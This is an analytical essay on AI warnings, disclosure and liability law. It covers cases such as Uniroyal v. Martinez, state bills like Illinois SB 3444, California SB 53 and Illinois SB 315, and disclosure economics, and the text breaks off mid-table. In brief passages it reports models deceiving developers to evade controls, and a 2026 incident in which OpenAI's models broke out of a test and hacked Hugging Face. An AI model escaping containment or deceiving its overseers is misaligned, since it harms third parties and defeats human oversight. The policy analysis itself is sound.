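# Can warnings and disclosure reduce severe, irreversible technology risks?

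## What warnings, disclosure and liability are meant to do

A warning is a message about a hazard, meant to help people avoid it. Disclosure is broader and means releasing information about a product or activity to its users, the public or a regulator. Governments have long required both for medicines, cigarettes and machinery, partly because telling people about a danger usually costs less than redesigning or banning the product. Lawmakers and companies now offer the same tools as an answer to severe risks from artificial intelligence, such as a chatbot that helps someone make a biological weapon. Whether information can reduce such risks depends on who receives it and what they can do with it.

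AI companies already publish warnings, limits on their liability, and disclosures about what their models can do. OpenAI has shown the line "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." at the bottom of the ChatGPT screen. *AI needs a warning label before it's too late*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece that calls for much stronger labels, complained that this was the company's only prominent notice. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) limit its liability to a user to the greater of $100 or what the user paid in the previous 12 months, and the user agrees to use the output at his or her "sole risk". In a report on its model Mythos 5, Anthropic treated the model as able to help with known chemical or biological weapons, but judged that it fell short of the company's threshold for novel ones.

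People call all of these disclosure, but they have little in common as safety measures. The on-screen line helps only if a user reads it and checks something. The liability cap is fine print, meaning standard contract terms that a user accepts without negotiating. It can bind a user who has never opened the page, if a court enforces it. The weapons report doesn't require ordinary users to do anything. It matters if outside experts, customers or officials read it and can put pressure on the company, though some proposals, such as Illinois SB 3444, would also shield developers from certain lawsuits in return for publishing such reports.

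### Users, the public and the authorities

A warning protects users only if they notice it, understand it, believe it and act on it. Suppose 80% of the users who reach each of these four steps complete it. Then only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%, would act on the warning, leaving most users unprotected.

Following a warning often takes more effort than reading it. In its longer notice, *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?*, OpenAI asks users to verify quotes, data and technical information, and not to mistake a confident tone for reliability. Anthropic gives similar advice about scrutinising anything high-stakes in *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses*. This is sensible, but it takes time that the chatbot was supposed to save, and sometimes knowledge that the user went to the chatbot to get. Legislators seem to have noticed the problem. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in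 *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found that the American states regulating companion chatbots have focused on telling users that they are talking to an AI, and also on safeguards for minors and protocols for users in crisis. Those safeguards and protocols do not depend on the user reading a notice.

Disclosure to the public and to markets works more indirectly. Someone has to read the document, judge the company's practices and compare them with a rival's. Then customers have to leave, investors have to sell, or journalists have to embarrass the company, and the company has to find it cheaper to change the product than to endure the pressure or rewrite the document. An advantage over warning labels is that individual users don't have to read anything. The Washington Examiner piece relies on this mechanism when it argues that companies behave differently once the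 law forces them to print warnings, but it offers no data.

There is some sign of the early steps happening in AI. MCNAIR, an outside group, reviewed Anthropic's weapons judgement on a later model, Mythos 5.1, and urged the company to develop new tests for the novel-weapons threshold and to commission independent risk assessments. MCNAIR could not have written that review if Anthropic had kept its reasoning private, but it could only make recommendations, which Anthropic was free to decline. The same limit applies to readers of the report on Mythos 5.1. They learn that Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as low, up from very low, but it is much less obvious what they should do with that information.

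Regulators and courts, unlike the public, can inspect, order changes and punish. The information they use need not be public. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, makers of machines with self-evolving behaviour must ensure that the machine records data on its safety-related decisions and keeps the data for a year, so that a national authority can ask for it. For this to reduce risk, an official has to request the data, have the expertise to interpret it, and hold the legal power to demand a fix. Without that power, filing information with a regulator achieves no more than putting it in a press release, and less if the filing is confidential.

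van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, describe three ways in which the law can push a developer towards safety. It can require precautions in advance, penalise a company that skips them, or make the company pay damages once harm has occurred. Disclosure can feed any of these. The threat of damages is the one that proposals for legal immunity would weaken, so the basic rules on liability matter for everything that follows.

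### When a company has to pay

Tort law lets injured people sue for compensation. Its default standard is negligence, which means liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. A developer that releases a model without checking for foreseeable misuse may be negligent, but one that takes the precautions a careful developer would take is not, even if the model later contributes to an injury. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that a company owes this duty to everyone it foreseeably puts at risk, and that the duty does not come from a contract. OpenAI's terms are an agreement between OpenAI and its user, so a third party who neither bought nor used the product never accepted the $100 cap.

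Strict liability makes defendants liable for harm they cause, whether or not they took reasonable care. American courts apply it to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI development could conceivably qualify, but they note that courts are quite hesitant to add new activities.

A design defect is a fault in the plan for a product, rather than in its manufacture or warnings. The usual American test comes from the Third Restatement of Torts, a summary of case law that the American Law Institute publishes and many courts follow. Under this test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risk and omitting it made the product not reasonably safe. According to an essay in the legal review Jotwell, the Restatement's drafters kept strict liability for manufacturing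 defects and chose this lower standard for the rest, so courts weigh costs and precautions in a design-defect case much as they do in a negligence case.

A failure-to-warn claim alleges that a product was unsafe because its warnings or instructions were inadequate. Causation is hard to prove because nobody can observe whether the victim would have read a better label. *Inadequate Product Warnings and Causation*, written when the Third Restatement was still a draft, reports that most courts presumed that a better warning would have prevented the injury. It argues that courts should keep this presumption because sellers would otherwise have too little incentive to warn about risks they cannot remove.

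It is unsettled whether the product rules apply to AI. In May 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues thought the most common view was that the rules did not apply, except where software is part of a physical product. EPIC's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products* discusses a later bill that would apply them to chatbots and make chatbot providers strictly liable.

### What a warning does for the person who issues it

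A warning can shift legal responsibility as well as change behaviour, because it gives the seller grounds to argue that an injured person knew the danger and went ahead. People tend to confuse these two functions, and the Texas Supreme Court's decision in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998) helps distinguish them.

Roberto Martinez was mounting a 16-inch tyre on a 16.5-inch rim when it exploded and injured him. A yellow and red label on the tyre warned users never to do this and showed a worker flying through the air. His lawyers did not claim that the label was inadequate. Martinez believed the rim was 16 inches because he had just taken a 16-inch tyre off it. The label also called for a mounting machine, but his employer had not given him a working one. Someone in his position could have noticed, understood and believed the label and still have mounted the wrong tyre.

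Goodrich, the manufacturer, relied on the legal function. An older rule, Comment j of the Second Restatement, allowed a seller who gave a warning to assume that people would read and heed it, and did not treat a product as defective if it was safe when used as the warning directed. Under that rule, a label protected the seller even if nobody read it. The Third Restatement rejects the rule. It notes that a warning may never reach users, or that users may be too inattentive or unmotivated to follow it, and concludes that a warning is no substitute for a reasonably safe design. *Remove Child Before Washing*, an article on whether a warning can cure a dangerous design, calls the conflict between the two rules obvious.

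The Texas court sided with the newer rule. An expert had testified that a stronger bead (the wire-reinforced edge that grips the rim) would have prevented the explosion. A competitor had used that type of bead since 1977, and Goodrich adopted one in 1991, a year after it made the tyre that injured Martinez. The court held that a jury could find the design defective despite the clear label.

The case also shows that a warning can work on most users and still fail to protect its author from liability. The dissenting judges pointed out that few accidents of this kind had been reported involving tyres with this label, so perhaps the label was quite good at changing behaviour. The majority accepted that this was relevant but did not think it settled the matter, and Goodrich still had to pay. A liability clause, in turn, can protect its author without making anyone more careful. Evidence that a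 court upheld a disclaimer is therefore not evidence that the disclaimer prevented an accident, or vice versa.

### Remove the hazard, guard against it, then warn

Safety engineers follow a rule similar to the one the Texas court adopted. They first try to remove the hazard, then to put a guard between it and the person, and only then to warn about whatever danger is left. The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to follow these steps "in the order given". The regulation will become mandatory on 20 January 2027, according to the automation company Pilz's *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023).

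The US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E*, a safety standard for military systems, has a longer version. Its 2012 text ranks five measures by decreasing effectiveness:

1. Choose a design that eliminates the hazard.
2. Alter the design to make an accident less likely or less severe.
3. Add engineered features or devices that interrupt an accident in progress.
4. Install devices that detect the danger and alert people to it.
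5. Rely on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment.

The department tells programmes to avoid using the fifth measure alone for hazards in the two most severe categories. AcqNotes' *System Safety Precedence* reproduces an earlier, stricter wording, which prohibited written warnings as the only safeguard against such hazards without a specific waiver. I find the 2012 text's rule about bookkeeping more telling than its ranking of measures.

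 However much training or warning a team provides, it may not record the hazard as eliminated.

In *Hierarchies of Hazard Control*, Jensen criticises the standard lists for sorting precautions into types and then assuming that the types fall neatly into an order of effectiveness. He proposes instead to eliminate the hazard first, then use engineering controls, then administrative methods. Measures that rely on people following instructions, such as warnings, come last in his scheme too.

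Safer design comes first because it protects people who are tired, rushed or mistaken, while a sign works only if each of them does the right thing each time. One of Goodrich's own engineers agreed at the trial that people may miss a warning but always encounter the design. The Third Restatement accepts, however, that an adequate warning will normally be enough where no reasonable alternative design exists. For a chatbot, the equivalent order would be to leave a dangerous capability out of the model, then to filter requests or restrict access, and then to notify users. Much of the dispute is likely to be about whether the earlier steps are feasible at a tolerable cost.

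### Severity and irreversibility

A harm is severe if it is large, and irreversible if nobody can undo it or make up for it afterwards. A minor burn is neither, since it heals. Losing a file with no backup is irreversible but usually trivial. A billion-dollar computer outage is severe, but engineers can restore the service, and the company responsible can pay for the losses if it has the money. A pandemic that kills millions is both severe and irreversible.

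The Department of Defense combines the two in a single scale. Its "catastrophic" category includes any death, any irreversible significant damage to the environment, and any loss of $10 million or more, so both the outage and the pandemic would qualify. That may suit a programme manager who has to rank hazards, but it obscures whether people can learn from early harms, which matters a great deal for warnings. They can when the harms are small or repairable. In 1972 an American tyre manufacturers' association heard reports of mismatched tyres and rims and moved to add a cautionary statement to its documents. Competitors improved the bead over the following decade, and injured people sued. This process was slow, and terrible for those injured, but each accident left nearly everyone else alive to benefit from the correction. A harm that is both vast and irreversible leaves no such chance to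 learn, and damages cannot make up for that if the company is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay what a court would award.

Any warning or disclosure raises three questions: who must act on the information, whether they can, and what happens if some of them do not. The user must act on the line at the bottom of the ChatGPT screen, can often do so by checking another source, and in many cases will suffer only a wrong answer if they don't. The tyre label was harder to act on, because Martinez lacked the right equipment and was mistaken about the rim. If a model could help with a biological weapon, a user who wants the weapon has no wish to heed a notice, and the potential victims may never have seen one and could do little if they had. That leaves the developer and the authorities to act, and a single user who gets past them may be enough to cause the harm.

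## Bills and laws that answer catastrophic AI risk with published documents

Since 2025, American legislators have written several bills and laws meant to reduce catastrophic AI risk by getting developers to publish documents. Some require the documents, while others offer protection from lawsuits in return for them. As a result, two bills that call for almost the same documents can leave a developer in very different legal positions.

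### Illinois SB 3444

Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, in February 2026. The bill covers companies that train "frontier models", meaning models that take more than 10^26 computational operations to train or cost more than $100 million in computing. Those companies are probably OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and few others.

The whole bill depends on the term "critical harm", which means death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, that a frontier model caused or "materially enabled". The harm must also result from either the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or conduct by the model itself, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it. An attack on a power grid in which a hacker steers a model step by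 step seems to meet neither condition, so ordinary law would still apply.

For disasters inside the definition, the developer "shall not be held liable" if it did not cause them intentionally or recklessly and if it published two documents. Recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and going ahead anyway, which is much worse than carelessness. The bill would therefore remove negligence claims, and any strict liability claims, for the worst outcomes. Unlike OpenAI's $100 cap, the bill would also bind the family of someone who had never heard of the model.

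Oddly, the bill's size threshold would shield a developer from negligence claims only when the harm is large enough. Suppose a careless developer releases a model that helps a terrorist kill 99 people with a nerve agent. The victims' families could sue the developer for negligence as usual. If one more person died, the bill would bar all of those claims, provided the developer had published the required documents.

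The more important document is a "safety and security protocol". It must give a high-level summary of seven things:

- how the developer tests for critical harm;
- the thresholds at which it treats a model as a critical risk;
- its safeguards, and how it judges whether they work;
- whether and how it uses outside assessors;
- its cybersecurity;
- how it monitors models that it deploys itself;
- how it decides that a model needs further assessment.

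None of these items has a minimum standard. It seems a developer could satisfy the fourth by writing "We do not use outside assessors." For each risk threshold, the developer need only give examples of what it "may" do on reaching it. A company could therefore qualify by promising very little and keeping that promise.

The bill requires a company to keep its promise as well as publish it, but it requires adherence "prior to the release of the frontier model". On the natural reading, a company that stopped monitoring for misuse a week after release would keep its immunity unless a court found that reckless.

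The other document is a transparency report, due when the model is released. It names the model and summarises the test results and the steps taken to address any risks. The developer may redact either document to protect security, trade secrets or "proprietary information", and does not have to explain what it has removed.

A developer can also skip the documents if it does not reasonably foresee any material difference, in capabilities or in risks of critical harm, between the new model and one it has already evaluated in a similar way. This exemption is sensible for minor updates, but the developer makes the comparison itself, and may make it before running the tests that would reveal an unexpected difference.

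Under SB 3444, a developer with a similar protocol also counts as compliant if it agrees to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the European Union's AI Act, or if it signs an agreement that lets a federal agency evaluate its models. OpenAI had lobbied for something similar in California the year before, in a letter from its head of global affairs to Governor Gavin Newsom (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). SB 3444 would also accept compliance with another state's "substantially similar" framework. A company already obeying California's law, which grants no immunity, could therefore arguably have gained immunity in Illinois without doing anything new.

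No official would review any of this when the developer posted it, and the bill contains no fines. The first serious check would come in court after a catastrophe, when the developer claimed immunity and the victims' lawyers tried to show that it had ignored its own protocol.

### OpenAI's support, the objections and the retreat

OpenAI testified for the bill. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* quotes company spokesperson Jamie Radice as saying that approaches like this one reduce the risk of serious harm while getting the technology to people and businesses. The company also argued that the bill would help harmonise state rules with federal ones. Harmonisation is a benefit for a company facing fifty legislatures and a reason for states to adopt similar disclosure rules, but it does not explain why those rules should come with immunity.

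Anthropic opposed the bill. Its head of state government relations, Cesar Fernandez, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). That overstates the protection, since developers would remain liable if they were reckless or if their model did less than critical harm. Anthropic also competes with OpenAI and was backing a rival bill.

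Anat Lior, who teaches law at Drexel University, told Munis that intent or recklessness is not a common standard for companies engaged in highly dangerous activities. She said the defendant's state of mind typically does not matter in such cases, which describes strict liability. She added that proving intent would be very hard where AI is involved. Negligence is a more realistic comparison for frontier AI than strict liability, but SB 3444 falls well short of both standards.

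Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the approach "pretty indefensible" because it would give developers near-total protection from liability for extreme events in exchange for meeting a very weak requirement. His position is unsurprising, since he has worked with legislators in New York and Rhode Island on bills that would increase developers' liability, but he is right that the text requires little of developers.

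The bill would reward companies for publishing transparency reports, but its recklessness test would also give them a reason to keep those reports vague. Whether a company was reckless depends largely on what it knew, and a frank report is good evidence of that. A developer that wrote "our tests suggest this model could help a novice make a nerve agent" and released the model anyway would give plaintiffs strong evidence of recklessness. One that wrote "we identified some areas for continued monitoring" would be safer in court.

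The public seems to have opposed the bill, though the evidence is thin. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) reproduces a Wired report in which Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, said that 90% of Illinois residents in the group's poll opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The group opposed the bill, and few people would say yes to such a blunt question.

By May OpenAI had changed its position, or at least how it described that position. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* quotes written testimony to the Illinois Senate in which OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer wrote that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". According to Niedermeyer, OpenAI had backed the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach to safety, and some people had mistaken the company's silence on the safe harbour for an endorsement.

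This is hard to reconcile with the bill's structure. A developer has to write the protocol and the report only if it wants immunity, so without the safe harbour SB 3444 would require almost nothing. Transformer notes that the bill's sponsor had also described it as "an initiative of OpenAI". Still, the testimony is a clear public disavowal, and OpenAI endorsed a stronger bill, SB 315, at the same time.

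SB 3444 never came to a vote. The Senate extended the bill's committee deadline several times and then sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's status page, *AI Model Safety* (2026).

### The RISE Act and the professional in the middle

An earlier federal bill proposes a similar but narrower trade. Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (RISE Act) in June 2025. It would protect developers from civil liability for errors their products make while a "learned professional", such as a doctor, lawyer or engineer, is using them to serve a client.

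To qualify for immunity, a developer must publish a model card, which describes the product's training data, evaluations, limits and safeguards, and a model specification, which includes the standing instructions that shape its behaviour. It must also give professionals clear documentation of the known ways the product fails. The rules on secrecy are much tighter than in SB 3444. A developer may redact only the specification, only to protect trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction in writing. It must update the documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a new and material failure. If it misses an update, it loses immunity for later harm that the missed update causes. A developer that commits reckless or wilful misconduct loses immunity altogether.

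Information is more likely to work here because it goes to somebody who can use it. A radiologist whose AI tool is known to miss small tumours in dense tissue can read the documentation, look at the scan herself and overrule the tool. She could also be sued or lose her licence. Senator Lummis's office relies on this in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) when it denies that the bill creates blanket immunity, since professionals would still have a duty to verify the system's output.

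The bill still places a heavy burden on her. Its definition of an error includes false output that a reasonable developer could have foreseen would cause harm, so it would excuse the developer for some mistakes that the developer was better placed to fix than she was. Her patient, who chose neither the tool nor this arrangement, could recover damages only from her. The model card need only match the rigour of "industry peers", so the standard drops if the whole industry becomes less rigorous. The arrangement also does not carry over to the risks SB 3444 addresses, because no licensed professional stands between a frontier model and a person trying to make a weapon with it.

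### Disclosure without immunity

California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws that require similar documents and give developers no immunity for producing them. In 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a more demanding California bill, and convened a group of experts whose report shaped its successor, SB 53. SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), became the first of the three laws when he signed it in September 2025.

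SB 53 puts its main duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, comply with it, and summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a new model. They also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, but these summaries are not made public. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Developers may redact what they publish, but must describe and justify what they remove and keep the full version for five years.

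California's law defines catastrophic risk much as SB 3444 defines critical harm, with a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. It adds cases in which a model evades its developer's control. Developers in California must plan for and report on risks that meet the threshold, whereas under SB 3444 victims lost their claims once the harm reached it.

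California's legislators softened the bill before passing it. An earlier version required annual outside audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but the enacted law does not. Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, which describes the approach as "very light-touch".

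New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* lists the duties the act shares with California's law: safety frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblower protection. The two laws' definitions and enforcement mechanisms are nearly identical, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. New York's bill also began with an audit requirement, which legislators removed after industry opposition.

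Illinois restored the audit requirement in SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. From January 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, one who has no financial interest in the developer and whose pay cannot depend on the result. The auditor sees the unredacted documents. The developer must then publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

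In a Daily Herald opinion piece, *Illinois is showing the nation how to govern AI*, OpenAI's Ann O'Leary argued that the state would no longer have to rely on companies' own claims that they comply. She is right, and this is a real improvement on SB 3444. But the auditor checks compliance with the law and the developer's own framework, and the law only lists topics for the framework to cover. If a company sets its danger threshold far too high and applies it faithfully, an auditor could find it fully compliant.

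The penalties are small for companies of this size. Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, such as breaking its own framework, and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company that only just meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. Only the attorney general can sue under the Act, but the Act expressly preserves rights and remedies under other laws. A victim's family could still sue for negligence, and might well use the published framework to show what the company had promised.

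Incident reports may be the most valuable part of these laws for preventing a catastrophe, if they cover near misses. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days in California and 72 hours in Illinois, or within 24 hours in either state if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, such as a loss of control that kills or injures someone. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

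A serious escape that hurts nobody could therefore go unreported. In 2026, OpenAI's models did break out of a test and hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Whether SB 53 required a report seems to depend on whether the models deceived OpenAI in the process. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reported in August that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, now wanted California to toughen it.

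### The case for transparency first

Supporters of these laws mostly argue that legislatures should require disclosure first and set specific safety requirements later. They mostly do not claim that publishing a document makes a model safe. In their view, frontier models change quickly, and the people who understand them best work for the companies that build them, so a legislature that prescribed particular tests today might well choose the wrong ones, or ones that would be obsolete within a year. If it first makes developers disclose how they assess risk, officials and outside experts can compare the methods, find out which ones work and write those into later rules.

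The findings at the start of SB 53 follow this reasoning. The California Legislature noted that developers had already been publishing frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. It expected that further legislation might be needed as smaller companies caught up. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who runs the AI company Elicit, made the same case more enthusiastically in a press release from Senator Wiener's office, predicting that the law would supply all the evidence needed for informed policy decisions. Illinois's statute requires a state agency to report on incidents and recommend changes to the law each year from 2029.

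The plan depends on having time to learn before anything irreversible happens. Illinois will get its first audits in 2028 and its first annual report in 2029. Legislators would then have to agree on a new rule, and developers would have to implement it. Anyone who thinks dangerous capabilities may arrive before then has reason to want other safeguards sooner.

If legislators cannot yet say what adequate safety looks like, liability is one option, because a court does not need to know in advance which tests every developer should run. It can decide afterwards whether a particular developer took reasonable care, given what the developer knew at the time. The same uncertainty counts against SB 3444, because legislators who cannot define adequate safety have no basis for declaring that two published documents amount to it. California's legislators seem to have understood this when they wrote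 into SB 53 that collective safety would also depend on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks.

The best argument for a safe harbour is that companies would be more candid if their disclosures could not be used against them in court. This argument has some merit, but SB 3444 would not have provided that protection, because it left recklessness claims open and a candid report would help to prove them. A legislature worried about candour could protect the documents instead of the company. California and Illinois partly do this by exempting incident reports from public-records requests.

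### Where federal proposals stand

President Trump warned states in late 2025 not to regulate AI. Six months later, as Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, reported, some of them were increasingly doing so anyway. OpenAI now presents the state laws as a route to a national standard. In Lehane (2026), *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, the company calls this "reverse federalism" and supports independent audits, incident reporting and federal testing of the most advanced systems. It also praises a draft federal framework from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. A federal law could equally displace the state ones. In June 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn was negotiating a package that would trade child-safety and deepfake protections for some pre-emption of state AI laws, according to Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*

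Two more recent proposals would require more than publication. One is a duty of care that Senate negotiators were discussing in September, under which the commerce secretary could request proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) attributed this to a Senate aide and a lobbyist. Officials would assess the developer's conduct under such a duty, rather than mainly its published documents, as they do under a disclosure law. Its effect would depend on what the secretary could do if the developer's answer was unconvincing.

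TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes how Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico obtained in October, would let the government stop a model's release. Independent evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department and possibly paid by the developer, would periodically assess the company and its models. If they found a risk of a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading control causing mass casualties or at least $1 billion in damage, they would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to tell the department. The department would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to block the model. No other federal agency could suspend the model.

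Of these proposals, Anthropic's draft gives the information to the people best placed to prevent an irreversible harm, because a judge could act on it before the harm occurred. However, they would have to prove in court that a model could cause a catastrophe that has not yet happened, which is hard. As of early December 2026, the duty of care and Anthropic's draft both still appear to be proposals.

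| Text | Who receives the information | What is checked | What the publisher gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 3444 (stalled) | Anyone who visits the developer's website | Nothing in advance; a court might examine adherence after a disaster | Immunity for critical harms, unless intentional or reckless |
| RISE Act (federal bill) | The public and licensed professionals | Nothing in advance; professionals must verify outputs | Immunity for errors in professional use, unless reckless or wilful |
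| California SB 53 | The public; the state emergency office | The attorney general can pursue violations; no outside audit | No immunity |
| New York RAISE Act | The public; state authorities | Enforcement much like California's; no outside audit | No immunity |
| Illinois SB 315 | The public; auditors; the state emergency agency and attorney general | Annual outside audit of compliance from 2028 | No immunity; victims keep existing claims |
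| Anthropic's draft federal bill | Evaluators, the Commerce Department and, if it seeks a block, a judge | The company and its models | Freedom from suspension by other federal agencies |

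## When a warning can reduce a risk: the economic and legal theory

The disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois are based on the expectation that publishing information will change how developers behave. In the early 1980s, economists worked out when it should. They found that under certain conditions, a seller will reveal even bad news about its product without a law requiring it to. Several of those conditions don't hold for catastrophic AI risk.

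### Why silence can give a seller away

Someone who knows that a ladder wobbles can buy a different one, offer less for it, or climb it carefully. All of these reduce the harm, and the lost sales give the maker a reason to fix the ladder. The maker's reason to disclose the wobble is less obvious.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of closed boxes that each hold between zero and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may be vague about it, but may not lie. A buyer who hears "at least six" should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. A buyer who hears nothing should conclude that the box is empty. The seller can foresee these conclusions, so it does best to state the true number.

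The same reasoning applies to hazards. Suppose ten firms sell phone chargers, and the chance that a charger catches fire is 1% for the safest brand, 2% for the next, and so on up to 10%. If no firm publishes its figure, buyers assume the average, 5.5%. The five safest firms can then charge more by publishing theirs. The average for the remaining five is 8%, so the firms at 6% and 7% publish too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst firm is silent and buyers can infer that its figure is 10%.

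Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of data and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. If communication costs nothing and the buyer can detect withholding, the buyer should assume that anything withheld is very unfavourable, so the salesman should disclose everything. Milgrom noted that the same model fits a firm trying to persuade its regulator.

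If markets worked like this, laws compelling particular disclosures would add little to a law against lying. In practice sellers often withhold information, and why they do so is one of the main questions in *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a survey of the research. One reason is that buyers won't be suspicious of a seller's silence about a hazard they have never heard of. Someone who doesn't know that chargers can catch fire will not wonder why there is no fire warning on the box. *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness* (Li, Peitz and Zhao, 2014) models a monopolist some of whose customers are unaware that its product might have a harmful effect. In the model, the firm is less likely to disclose when a larger share of customers is unaware.

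### What changes when the risk is catastrophic

In both the Grossman and Milgrom models, the buyer bears the consequences of a bad purchase. But if a terrorist uses an AI model to make a nerve agent, most of the dead will be strangers to the developer and its customers. Suppose that removing a model's safeguards makes it worth $2 a month more to each of 10 million users, because it refuses fewer legitimate requests. Suppose that removing them also causes $500 million a month in expected harm, spread evenly over 8 billion people. The total harm is 25 times the total benefit, but each user's share of the harm is only about six cents. A selfish user who knew all of this would still prefer the version without safeguards.

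Real users are not entirely selfish, and some business customers would pay to avoid any association with a massacre. But a safety report can protect strangers through customers' choices only to the extent that customers care about strangers. A developer that has spent heavily on protecting strangers may find that disclosing this hardly raises the price it can charge.

The seller may also be ignorant. Grossman's seller has counted the apples, but a frontier developer may learn what its model can do only after training it, or after a user finds out. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, observes that researchers do not fully understand how AI systems work or how to control them. When some sellers are ignorant, it is also easier for others to hide what they know. In an example from *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, the seller's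 tests are occasionally inconclusive. A seller with bad results can then stay silent and be mistaken for one with inconclusive results, so the buyer can no longer conclude from silence that the results were bad.

Requiring firms to disclose product risks can reduce how much they learn about those risks. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2006) argue that mandatory disclosure is better for consumers given the information firms already hold. But firms have more reason to test their products if they can withhold bad results, so they learn more when disclosure is voluntary, and society may be better off overall. The same holds when firms are liable for negligence. Under strict liability the two rules are equivalent, presumably because buyers expect compensation and so care less about the risk.

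This suggests that a disclosure law should require testing as well as publication. The laws in California and Illinois partly do this, but the developer still chooses the tests and can leave out one whose result it would rather not report.

Grossman's argument also applies only to claims that somebody can easily check, such as the weight of a diamond. The claim that "the risk of catastrophe from this model is low" is much more like a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which can't be easily checked. Customers cannot test the claim about the model, and a few years without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence for it. Outside experts could check it better if they saw the prompts that got past the safeguards and the instructions the model then gave, but publishing those might help an attacker. Developers therefore have a good reason to redact them, but readers cannot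 tell whether a redaction hides dangerous information or something that would embarrass the developer.

Grossman proposed warranties as a substitute for claims that nobody can verify. It is hard to describe how well a car is built but easy to see whether it breaks down, so a good carmaker can promise to pay if it does. A seller who offers less than a full warranty therefore reveals that its product is poor. OpenAI's $100 liability cap probably tells customers little, even though it should alarm them on Grossman's reasoning, because software companies routinely disclaim liability and it would be odd to infer that they all sell dangerous products. Even if a company did promise to pay for a catastrophe, the promise would be worth no more than its assets.

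Disclosure to an official avoids some of these problems. An official can act on behalf of strangers, read dangerous details in confidence and employ people who understand them. An official also seems more likely than a shopper to behave like Milgrom's sceptical decision-maker. If a developer had to satisfy an agency before releasing a model, the agency could treat any gap in the evidence as bad news, and the developer would have a reason to fill it. Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government would instead have to persuade a judge that the model was dangerous, so a gap in the evidence would tend to favour the developer. However, an agency that demanded proof of safety from developers would hold back some safe models whose makers could not supply it.

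### When one user is enough

A warning can reach the right people and change what many of them do, yet barely reduce the chance of a catastrophe. Suppose N people use a model, and each independently has a small probability q of causing a disaster with it. The chance that none of them does so is (1 − q)^N, or about exp(−Nq). The chance of at least one disaster is then about 1 − exp(−Nq), where Nq is the expected number of disasters.

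With 100 million users and a q of one in 100 million, Nq is 1 and the chance of at least one disaster is 63%. How much real warnings change behaviour is an empirical matter, but suppose a warning halves q for every user.

| Expected disasters (Nq) | Chance of at least one | Chance after halving q | Cut in q needed to reach a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 4.9% | 90% |
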